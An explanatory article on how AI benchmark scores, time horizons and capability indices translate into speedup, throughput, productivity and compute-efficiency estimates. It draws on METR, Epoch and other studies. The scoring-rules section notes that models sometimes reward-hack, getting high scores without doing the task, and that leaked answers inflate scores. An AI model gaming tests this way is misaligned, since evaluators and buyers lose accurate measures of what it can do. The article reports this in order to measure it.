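# Measuring AI capability gains and converting them into estimates of throughput and productivity

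## The steps from a better model to more output

A capability gain is an improvement in what an AI system can do on a defined set of tasks under defined conditions. Developers usually report such gains as scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems with a fixed way of marking the answers. Employers and forecasters mostly want to know how much more finished work people produce with the better system, and what that work is worth. Converting benchmark scores into these estimates takes several steps of measurement and arithmetic, and a factor that is right at one step is usually wrong at the next.

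Much of the evidence comes from software engineering, where people adopted AI early and ordinary work leaves detailed records. Engineers change a shared codebase by submitting pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes that a colleague reviews before merging them. The first widely used AI tools for this work, from 2022, suggested the next lines as a programmer typed. Coding agents, which spread from early 2025, take a written instruction, edit files and run the code, and some return a complete PR.

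### The chain

The steps, in order, are benchmark score, success on real tasks, time saved per task, output per worker, output of the organisation and value.

A benchmark score overstates success on real tasks when the people receiving the work apply a stricter standard than the benchmark's automated tests. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, checked this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source software projects. Four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project's code, reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of those that had passed the tests. This estimate accounts for inconsistency in the maintainers' judgments, since they also rejected about a third of a set of human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could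 not revise their work after comments, so newer systems, or the same ones with feedback, might do better. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that it is unclear how directly benchmark results translate into productivity, given the difficulty of fitting AI into real work.

Using a model for a task saves less time than the task would take by hand, because a person still has to instruct the system, check the result and redo the failures. The Decoder reported that, in usage data from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, requests sent by other software succeeded roughly 60% of the time on tasks under one hour and about 45% of the time on tasks over five hours. Accounting for success rates halved the estimated productivity gain.

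Output per worker rises by less than the speedup on individual tasks, because AI speeds up only part of the working day. METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who codes with AI for four hours and sits in meetings for the other four. If AI makes the coding four times faster, the researcher does coding that would take sixteen hours without AI. Including the meetings, the researcher does twenty hours' worth of work in eight hours, or 2.5 times as much as without AI.

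When one person's finished work is the next person's input, an organisation's output is not the sum of what each worker produces. *Queue & AI* (2026) describes a software team whose engineers write more code with an AI assistant, while review queues lengthen and senior engineers spend more time correcting the code they receive. In the paper's model, AI lowers the average time per task but makes very slow tasks more common, and other work waits behind them.

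Lastly, output is the number of things produced, and the extra ones may be worth less than the earlier ones or go unused.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured several of these steps at once. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted AI tools with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. For developers who had adopted autocomplete and both types of coding agent, lines of code rose by a factor of 17.3, pull requests by 2.5, the number of projects they worked on by 1.5 and software releases by 1.3. The size of the reported gain therefore depends heavily on which output is counted. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Developers chose whether to adopt the tools, so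 part of the difference may reflect who adopts and when, although the study applied the same method to non-AI tools as a check.

The factor does not have to shrink at every step. AI can enable valuable work that nobody would have attempted before, and a comparison of task times does not count that work.

### Speedup, throughput, productivity and value

Much confusion comes from using one word for several of these quantities. A hypothetical translator works 40 hours a week. Each document takes her three hours to translate and one hour of correspondence with the client, so she finishes ten a week. She earns $200 per document, which is $2,000 a week or $50 an hour.

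*Speedup* is the time a piece of work takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. If an AI system cuts the time someone spends translating from three hours to one and a half, the speedup on translating is 2x.

*Throughput* is units of finished work per period. The correspondence still takes an hour, so each document now takes her two and a half hours. She finishes sixteen a week, and her throughput has risen by a factor of 1.6.

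*Productivity* is the value of output per unit of input, usually per hour worked. Suppose the six extra documents are jobs she used to turn away because they pay only $100 each. Her week now brings in $2,600, or $65 an hour, and her productivity has risen by a factor of 1.3.

The *value multiplier* is the factor by which AI raises the value of a person's work once they have changed which tasks they do. Hers is also 1.3, because her hours have not changed. If she had needed 52 hours to earn the $2,600, it would still be 1.3, but her productivity would be back at $50 an hour.

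"Uplift" is a loose term for the factor by which AI raises what a person achieves. It can refer to time or value, so it is of little use until the speaker specifies which. The two can differ widely. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median self-reported gain was 3x in speed and between 1.4x and 2x in value, depending on how METR worded the question about value.

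Companies often use throughput to stand for productivity because merged pull requests are easier to count than value. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineering productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company nearly reached that goal in the tenth month. Working longer explains at most a fifth of the rise, and the added pull requests were larger than before, so engineers had not simply split the same work into smaller pieces. The researchers still call throughput only a proxy for productivity.

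### Converting time saved into speedup

Some sources report the share of time that AI saves and others report a multiplier. Let *T* be the time a task takes without AI and *r* the share of that time that AI removes. The task then takes *T*(1 − *r*), and

speedup = *T* / [*T*(1 − *r*)] = 1/(1 − *r*).

A speedup *s* saves a share *r* = 1 − 1/*s* of the original time. If AI makes the task slower, *s* is below 1 and *r* is negative.

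| Change in time with AI | *r* | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 19% more | −0.19 | 0.84x |
| 18% less | 0.18 | 1.22x |
| 50% less | 0.50 | 2x |
| 80% less | 0.80 | 5x |
| 90% less | 0.90 | 10x |
| 95% less | 0.95 | 20x |

Three of these rows are published results. The 80% comes from Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), an analysis of 100,000 conversations. The 19% and the 18% come from trials in which METR (2026) randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer (0.98x to 0.72x their speed without it). In a second trial that began in August 2025, some of the same developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more (1.61x to 0.92x). METR considers the second set of data unreliable because developers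 who expected a lot from AI tended to stay out of the trial or hold back the tasks they least wanted to do by hand, so the true speedup was probably larger.

The speedup multiplier rises steeply as the share of time saved approaches 100%. On a ten-hour job, a 5x speedup saves eight hours, and a 10x speedup saves only one hour more. Someone who estimates a 90% time saving when the true figure is 80% will therefore report twice the actual speedup.

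Percentages given as "faster" are ambiguous. "56% faster" is a 2.27x speedup if it means 56% less time, but a 1.56x speedup if it means 56% more work per hour. Readers could also mistake a speedup for a slowdown because of its sign, as when METR writes the 18% reduction in time as a speedup of −18%.

Averaging the speedups of individual tasks can also overstate the overall speedup. If AI does one one-hour task ten times faster and leaves a second one-hour task unchanged, the average of the two speedups is 5.5x. But the two hours of work now take an hour and six minutes, which is a speedup of 1.8x. The overall speedup is the total time without AI divided by the total time with it.

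### An example team

The later calculations use a hypothetical team of ten software engineers. Each works 40 hours a week: 16 writing code, 8 reviewing colleagues' code, and 16 on design, meetings and operations (keeping the live software running). Each engineer finishes four code changes a week, so a change takes 4 hours of coding and 2 hours of review.

A seller offers the team a new AI system that is "10 times faster at coding". How many more changes will the team finish in a week?

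The seller's phrase does not give enough information to work that out. Converting it, or any similar claim, into an estimate of output requires knowing which tasks the number covers, what the baseline was, what the gain costs, whether quality was maintained, and who did the measuring.

People use AI where they expect it to help, so a speedup measured on those tasks leaves out the rest of their work. When METR analysed January 2026 transcripts from seven of its own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it estimated speedups from about 1.5x to about 13x. METR treats these as a soft upper bound on the staff's real gain, partly because work done without the agent never appears in the transcripts. The age of the code also matters. He et al. found that pull requests rose mostly in newer parts of their company's codebase and barely in the old ones. A demonstration on a new project may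 therefore be weak evidence of the gain for a team that maintains ten-year-old software.

**A speedup figure depends on its baseline.** "Ten times faster" could mean faster than an engineer with no AI, or faster than the same engineer with last year's tool. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research and practitioner reports on AI-assisted programming, traces the largest documented multiplier in its collection to a developer who reported roughly five times more output with one AI tool than with another. That comparison did not include unassisted work. If a team's current tool already makes a task 5x faster than working unaided, a system that is 10x faster than working unaided is only 2x faster than the current tool.

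Using AI tools takes money for licences and computing, and it also takes other people's time. The company that He and colleagues studied placed no limit on its engineers' use of AI tools, and each reviewer there ended up handling about twice as many pull requests. A count of merged pull requests doesn't measure the money or the time.

Two finished changes are comparable only if they are equally good, and in the second METR trial some developers said the quality of their finished work differed depending on whether they could use AI. Indirect signs of quality can be hard to interpret. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, which is reassuring, but human reviewers also increasingly approved changes without comment, and a less thorough review has fewer chances to catch a fault.

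**Who measured it?** Claude estimated the task times behind Anthropic's 80% figure from the conversations alone, and Anthropic acknowledges that this method leaves out the time people spend checking and refining the answers. Users may not be better judges. In METR's early 2025 trial, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their task times by 40 percentage points on average. METR's employees, who know that result well, reported the smallest gains in value of any group in METR's 2026 survey. They may have corrected for the known bias, overcorrected for it, or done work that AI helps with less.

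## Choosing a capability measure and reading its units

An estimate of extra output has to start from a measure of how much better the new system is. Developers and evaluators mostly report the percentage of a benchmark's tasks that a model solves, the length of task it can complete, or an index fitted to many benchmarks. "Twice as good" means something different on each of the first two scales and has no meaning on the index.

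### Percentage of tasks solved

If one model solves 40% of a benchmark's tasks and another solves 80%, the second solves twice as many of those tasks. How large a difference in ability this reflects depends on which tasks the designers chose. On a benchmark with 40 easy tasks and 60 hard ones, a model that solves only the easy ones scores 40%. If the designers had written 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, the same model would score 80%.

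Near the top of the scale, the failure rate is more useful than the success rate. A rise in the success rate from 90% to 95% halves the number of tasks a person has to redo, while a rise from 50% to 55% reduces it by only a tenth.

The usable range of a benchmark is often narrower than 0% to 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that random guessing earns about 25% on four-option multiple-choice questions, and that errors in a benchmark can hold even a very good model below 100%. Within the usable range, a benchmark separates models best when their ability is close to the difficulty of its questions. According to the essay *A benchmark is a sensor*, a set of questions of similar difficulty can therefore detect small differences, but only within a narrow range of ability. Varying the difficulty widely extends that range, but the results are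 noisy because there are few questions at each level.

### Time horizon

A time horizon expresses a model's ability in hours of skilled human work. It is usually the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's method with 170 tasks that take people from one second to 30 hours. One of the shortest is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. A longer one, which takes eight hours, is to make a program for testing trading strategies run much faster.

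METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. It then ran each model about eight times on each task, marked every run as a success or a failure, and fitted this curve for each model:

P(success) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* = *b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The difference between the logarithms is the number of doublings from the task's length to the horizon. When *t* equals *h*, *x* is zero and the probability is 50%.

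METR's December 2025 figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 show how to use the curve. The model's horizon was 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, a difference of 3.42 doublings. An 80% success rate means four successes for every failure, so *x* for a 27-minute task must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.386. Dividing 1.386 by 3.42 gives *b* ≈ 0.41. A one-hour task is 2.27 doublings below the 50% horizon, so *x* is 0.92 and the predicted success rate is 71%.

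Now suppose a new model has twice the horizon and the same *b*.

| Task length | Success with a 289-minute horizon | Success with a 578-minute horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% | 94% |
| 27 minutes | 80% | 86% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 79% |
| 4 hours | 53% | 63% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 53% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 43% |

Doubling the horizon multiplies the odds of success by 1.5 at every task length, which raises the success rate by at most about ten percentage points. A buyer should therefore expect less than twice the work done from twice the horizon. Reaching 95% success on one-hour tasks with this *b* would take five doublings, to a horizon of about 154 hours.

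The slope *b* can matter as much as the 50% horizon, and for short tasks the 80% horizon is the better guide. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but Opus 4.5's is nearly eleven times shorter. A model with Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 289 minutes but an 80% horizon one-fifth as long would complete about 79% of one-hour tasks. Opus 4.5 would reach the same rate if its 50% horizon doubled.

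These calculations use an older result. METR has since re-estimated the same model's horizon at 320 minutes with a larger set of tasks, and newer models have much longer horizons. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, but warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads that model's 80% horizon from METR's chart as about four hours. If its 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours and its 80% horizon exactly four, the curve would give a 94% success rate on one-hour tasks.

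The 50% in the definition is an average across tasks, so the model's chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR first estimated GPT-5's time horizon at a little over two hours. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results across runs on the rest. Retrying helps only with that last group, so a team that plans to rerun every failed task shouldn't expect half of the reruns to succeed.

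Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty for AI barely changes between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

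A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the system works on its own. According to METR, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because many people could split them up.

### Fitted indices

Two models often have no benchmark in common, and a benchmark stops separating models once the best ones solve nearly all of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around both problems by joining 41 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes it, compares the method to chess ratings, which can cover puzzles as well as players. Each model has an ability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*:

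expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores climb from near zero to near 100% as models improve. The curve has the same shape as METR's, but METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, while Epoch infers difficulty from the models' scores. In the original paper, Ho and colleagues found the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI now fits the index with Bayesian methods, which also give a range of uncertainty.

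The same progress can look large on one benchmark and negligible on another. Ho and colleagues found that the ability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year on their paper's scale. If the slope is 3, a value invented for illustration, a gain of 0.55 lifts the score from 50% to 84% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the old model's ability. On a benchmark two units harder, the score rises from 0.2% to 1.3%, and on one that is a unit easier, from 95% to 99%.

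The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding the same number to every *C* and every *D* leaves the predictions unchanged. So does multiplying every *C* and *D* by a positive constant and dividing every slope by it. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, ratios of ECI scores are meaningless, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

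Differences between scores carry information, but how much is disputed. Epoch AI considers the scale linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that no available measure has this property, because each one tracks something related to capability and may distort it. This objection is serious when judging whether progress is speeding up, but matters less when only judging which of two models is better.

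Few people have a feel for ECI points. Converting them into time horizons makes them easier to interpret, but the result depends on the assumed conversion rate. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. That is 24 points above GPT-5, or 4.8 doublings, which would make its horizon 28 times as long. If a doubling takes six points instead, the factor is 16. Starting from METR's 214 minutes for GPT-5, the two estimates are 99 hours and 57 hours. Both are far above the range that METR considered reliable, so its published horizons can't be used to tell which is closer.

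A single number also doesn't show what each model is good at. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software issues described above, and worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images. The pattern was roughly the reverse for Google's Gemini models. A software team that chose a model by the index alone could therefore pick one that is worse at software work than an alternative.

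### Human times and the choice of tasks

METR's units are only as accurate as its human times, and long tasks are expensive to time. In its January 2026 revision, METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. In the original study, 286 of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and METR averaged only the times of those. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis by a pseudonymous writer, calculates that accounting for the failed attempts lengthens the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any one model's horizon.

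It also matters who is timed. When METR timed people on a small set of its own pull requests, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. Kwa and colleagues found that AI performance matched predictions based on the contractors' times but fell short of those based on the maintainers' times.

For the example team, this correction is larger than the gain from doubling the horizon. Its engineers spend four hours coding a change, and a four-hour task has a 53% chance of success on the Opus 4.5 curve. But these engineers know their code. If a contractor who doesn't know it would need 20 to 72 hours for the same change, the predicted success rate falls to between 17% and 30%. The range of hours comes from a handful of issues at one organisation, and its upper end is longer than any task in the original suite, so it indicates only the direction and rough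 size of the correction.

Using different tasks can affect the result as much as using a different model. In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks to its test suite, removed 15 and revised 53. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and the horizon of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

The selection also leans towards work a computer can mark. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack, and Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. In November 2026 METR published new measurements by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises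 a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, including some that call for judgment. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

### Hidden tests, leaked answers and faulty tasks

Coding benchmarks usually mark an answer by running tests that the model cannot see, because a model that could see them might write code that passes the tests without solving the problem. But hidden tests may check for details that aren't in the instructions, and so fail a correct answer.

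In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark. It found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly might therefore score no more than about 84%. OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. It concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, and found faulty tasks in it.

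Broken tests lower scores, while leaked answers raise them. A model that has memorised the expected solution can pass a broken test that would reject other correct solutions, so a rise from 80% to 90% on such a benchmark may reflect better recall. Tests can also inflate scores by accepting inadequate work. In the maintainers' review described earlier, about half the passing solutions were not good enough to merge.

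Such faults are common enough that Epoch now audits benchmarks routinely. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in another issue of *The Epoch Brief* that, in one batch of eight reviews, Epoch graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed. It could not reach a verdict on the other four because too little information about them had been disclosed.

Even a good benchmark becomes less informative once models solve nearly every task, because few failures remain and some of those come from errors in the benchmark. METR's suite has this problem with its longest tasks. Its first version had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and the upper confidence limit for Opus 4.5's time horizon was 4.4 times the estimate. With 31 such tasks, METR reduced this to 2.3 times, but the interval still runs from 170 to 729 minutes. A horizon 50% longer than the estimate would fall well inside that interval.

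### Scoring rules and test software

Two evaluators can give the same model the same tasks and report very different results, partly because they treat reward hacking differently. Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score without doing the task, which models sometimes do. METR searches its runs for this, and people review the suspicious ones. An evaluator can count such a run as a failure, exclude it, or keep its automatic score, and each more lenient choice gives a longer horizon.

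METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and estimated its horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the scoring. METR did not consider these figures robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of 4.6 doublings, or about twenty months of progress at one doubling every 131 days.

The other reason is the software that connects a model to a task, often called a scaffold or harness. It gives the model instructions, passes the model's actions to the computer and returns the results. When METR moved from one test system to another, the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same tasks rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while the estimate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. Chance variation between runs caused part of this, but o3 scored significantly better on the old system.

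A much larger difference appeared on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. The second harness used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long session. ARC Prize uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other developers' models, but 99.9% may be closer to what the product can do for a customer who uses those features. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with an older model's score on the standard harness would overstate the model's improvement, because part of the gain came from the harness.

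The test conditions can matter even more than this. Time horizons usually describe models that are allowed to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tests models without that reasoning, on questions from 43 benchmarks, and puts the 50% horizon of GPT-5.5 at about three minutes. That figure and METR's are in the same unit, but comparing them would not help a buyer choose a model.

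### Choosing a measure for a productivity question

The useful measure for the example team is the share of its own tasks that the system completes to the team's standard, broken down by task length and type. Public benchmarks rarely provide this. Benchmarks built from professional work, such as OpenAI's GDPval, come closer, and some AI developers now publish results from their own offices.

OpenAI's figures, which the Russian technology site ixbt.com reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), show how far these can fall below a benchmark. Its coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. A curve of METR's form through those two points crosses 50% at a little over two hours. This estimate is rough because it relies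 on two broad bands, but it is far below the 16 hours or more that METR reported for Mythos Preview in the spring. Success also varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases at monitoring training runs, but in 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved.

Naam calculates from such data that AI reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while horizons projected from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of this gap is expected, because employees who know the code finish a task faster than METR's contractors, so the same task counts as shorter. METR measured a 5-to-18-fold difference in speed, which is too small to explain the whole gap. The companies' stricter standards and vaguer instructions probably explain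 some of the rest, though Naam has already adjusted OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible requests.

An index such as the ECI is still reasonable for shortlisting models, but it is a poor way to decide how much work to give them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard for an employee.

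The team could run a similar test by giving the old and new systems the original instructions for recently finished changes and having reviewers judge the results without knowing which system produced them. The changes should be too recent to have appeared in either system's training data, and the engineers should record how long each one took them. The main difficulty is sample size. If the new system has twice the old one's horizon, success on four-hour tasks might rise from 53% to 63%, as in the table above. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the team would need nearly 400 changes per system, about ten weeks of the team's output. Giving both systems the same changes would reduce the number needed. With only 40 changes, the margin of error on each success rate is about 15 percentage points, which is narrow enough to identify a system that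 fails most of the time but too wide to confirm a doubled horizon.

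## Comparing models at equal compute and cost

A new model can score higher than an old one because its developer used more computing power to train it, found better training methods, let it compute longer on each task, or put better software around it. Buyers pay to use a model, not to train it, so they mostly need to compare systems at the same cost per task. Anyone judging whether a gain is likely to happen again also needs to know how much of it came from spending more on training.

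### Training compute and better algorithms

Algorithmic efficiency, *A*, is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If a developer learns to train an equally good model with half the compute, *A* doubles. Multiplying *A* by the training compute actually used, *T*, gives effective compute, and the usual assumption is that capability depends only on this product:

capability = *f*(*A* × *T*)

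A developer that doubles both *A* and *T* therefore has four times the effective compute.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use this formula in a model of how AI might speed up its own development. They put the slope at about 6.5 ECI points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute:

gain in ECI points = 6.5 × ln(new effective compute / old effective compute)

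Doubling effective compute is worth 6.5 × 0.693 = 4.5 points, and a tenfold increase is worth 6.5 × 2.303 = 15 points.

Fifteen ECI points is roughly a year's progress. The *Rosetta Stone* paper by Ho and colleagues reports a yearly gain of 0.55 units on its own scale. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are 20 points apart on the ECI and between 0.68 and 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale, depending on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a gain of 0.55 units is roughly 13 to 16 ECI points.

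The slope of 6.5 may be too high for training compute alone. It comes from a regression across many models, and newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so the slope can include gains that came from algorithms. Ho and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing models of different sizes within one family, which the developer had trained with the same methods and data. Their average slope for three families of Meta's Llama models was 0.168 units, or between 4 and 5 ECI points. At that slope, ten times the training compute adds 9 to 11 points.

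This choice has a large effect on estimates of algorithmic progress. Researchers can rarely observe *A* directly, so they usually infer it from the part of the improvement that training compute doesn't explain. Suppose the best models gain 15 points in a year while training compute grows 4.5-fold, which is the middle of the range that Cunningham and colleagues cite. With a slope of 6.5, a gain of 15 points takes e^(15/6.5), or ten times the effective compute. Dividing by 4.5 leaves a factor of 2.2 for algorithms. Lower slopes leave much more:

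| ECI points per log unit of compute | Growth in effective compute | Growth in training compute | Implied algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 (regression across models) | 10x | 4.5x | 2.2x |
| 4.5 (average of three Llama families) | 28x | 4.5x | 6.2x |
| 3.2 (Llama 3.1 only) | 109x | 4.5x | 24x |

A forecaster should therefore take the slope and the rate of algorithmic progress from the same source. Combining a slope of 6.5 with 6x algorithmic progress would predict 21 points a year, well above the observed pace.

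### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

Estimates agree fairly well when they cover only pre-training, the first and usually longest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on how well they predicted passages from Wikipedia and from another standard collection of text. The compute needed to reach a given level halved about every eight months, which is a fall of 2^(12/8), or 2.8x, a year. Most people quote it as 3x. The confidence interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a range of 5.3x to 1.8x a year. In a simpler comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, the compute needed to match GPT-2's text prediction fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year.

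These figures leave out what developers do after pre-training, such as fine-tuning a model to follow instructions or to reason at length. Estimates that include this work are higher, as expected, but they vary widely. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate 3.5x a year from time horizons. The *Rosetta Stone* paper has a central estimate of 6x, and Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate of 10x by its lead author, Anson Ho. Some other estimates range from 16x to 60x a year.

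Much of this spread could come from the slope. In the *Rosetta Stone* data, the capability of the best models at fixed compute rose by 0.297 units a year. Dividing by the average slope of 0.168 and taking the exponential gives e^1.77, or about 6x a year. Using the three Llama families separately gives 5x, 4x and 20x, with an interval of 7x to 50x for the last. A low slope can therefore easily produce a very high estimate. Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 result less than the others but saw no strong reason to drop it, and their full range is 1x to 50x.

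The estimate also depends on the choice of models. The 6x estimate is for the models that were most capable when they came out. When Ho and colleagues instead followed the models that got the most capability from their compute, the estimate rose to 9x.

A rate of 3x a year is a reasonable default for pre-training alone. For all of training, nobody has good enough data to choose between 3x and 10x, partly because developers have published little about training compute since 2024. A forecast that depends on this number should be run with both 3x and 10x.

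### Gains that depend on scale

Writing effective compute as *A* × *T* assumes that a better algorithm saves the same share of compute in a small training run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small language models with and without the main inventions of the past decade.

Most of the inventions saved little compute, usually less than half, and the saving hardly changed with scale. The large exception was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind current language models. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of text prediction, and 29 times less to reach a better level. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 352-fold saving.

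With the other changes they could account for, the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 is 3,360x, or 2.1x a year, compared with 22,000x in the 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. For a small training run, the total may be only about 20x, or 1.3x a year. A small developer's efficiency may therefore have risen more slowly than that of the largest companies. The figures for large runs are uncertain because the biggest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and extending the measured trend so far magnifies any small error in it.

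The rate also depends on which older algorithm is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. The efficiency of these models relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage increases with scale, but their efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer stays at 2x. An efficiency gain measured against a ten-year-old baseline is therefore weak evidence of improvement over last year's model.

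Multiplying the savings from separate inventions can also overstate their combined effect. In the small-scale experiments, multiplying the individual savings predicted a total of 21.7x, but all the changes together achieved 7.9x. A developer that announces five improvements and multiplies their savings may overstate the total in the same way.

The implications of scale dependence for future progress are less clear. If good algorithms only help in large training runs, progress should slow when compute stops growing. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected to have more compute each year. If compute were fixed, they might look for different algorithms.

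### More compute on each task

Neither *A* nor *T* includes inference compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on a task. If a new model scores higher because it reasons for ten times as long, the calculation above attributes the gain to better algorithms. This error can be large. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, was equivalent to using up to ten times the pre-training compute. Those models also cost much more to run.

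In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated how much of the improvement in benchmark scores was associated with higher spending on inference. They compared how fast scores rose overall with how fast they rose when the cost of running the benchmark was held fixed. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scores rose only about half as fast at fixed cost. The difference was much smaller for competition mathematics and SWE-bench Verified. Because the comparison is between different models, it can't prove that spending caused the gains, but it does show that rising scores on some benchmarks partly reflect higher spending.

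A single benchmark score gives a system's success rate at only one level of spending. Plotting each system's success rate against the money spent per task makes it possible to compare systems at the same spending.

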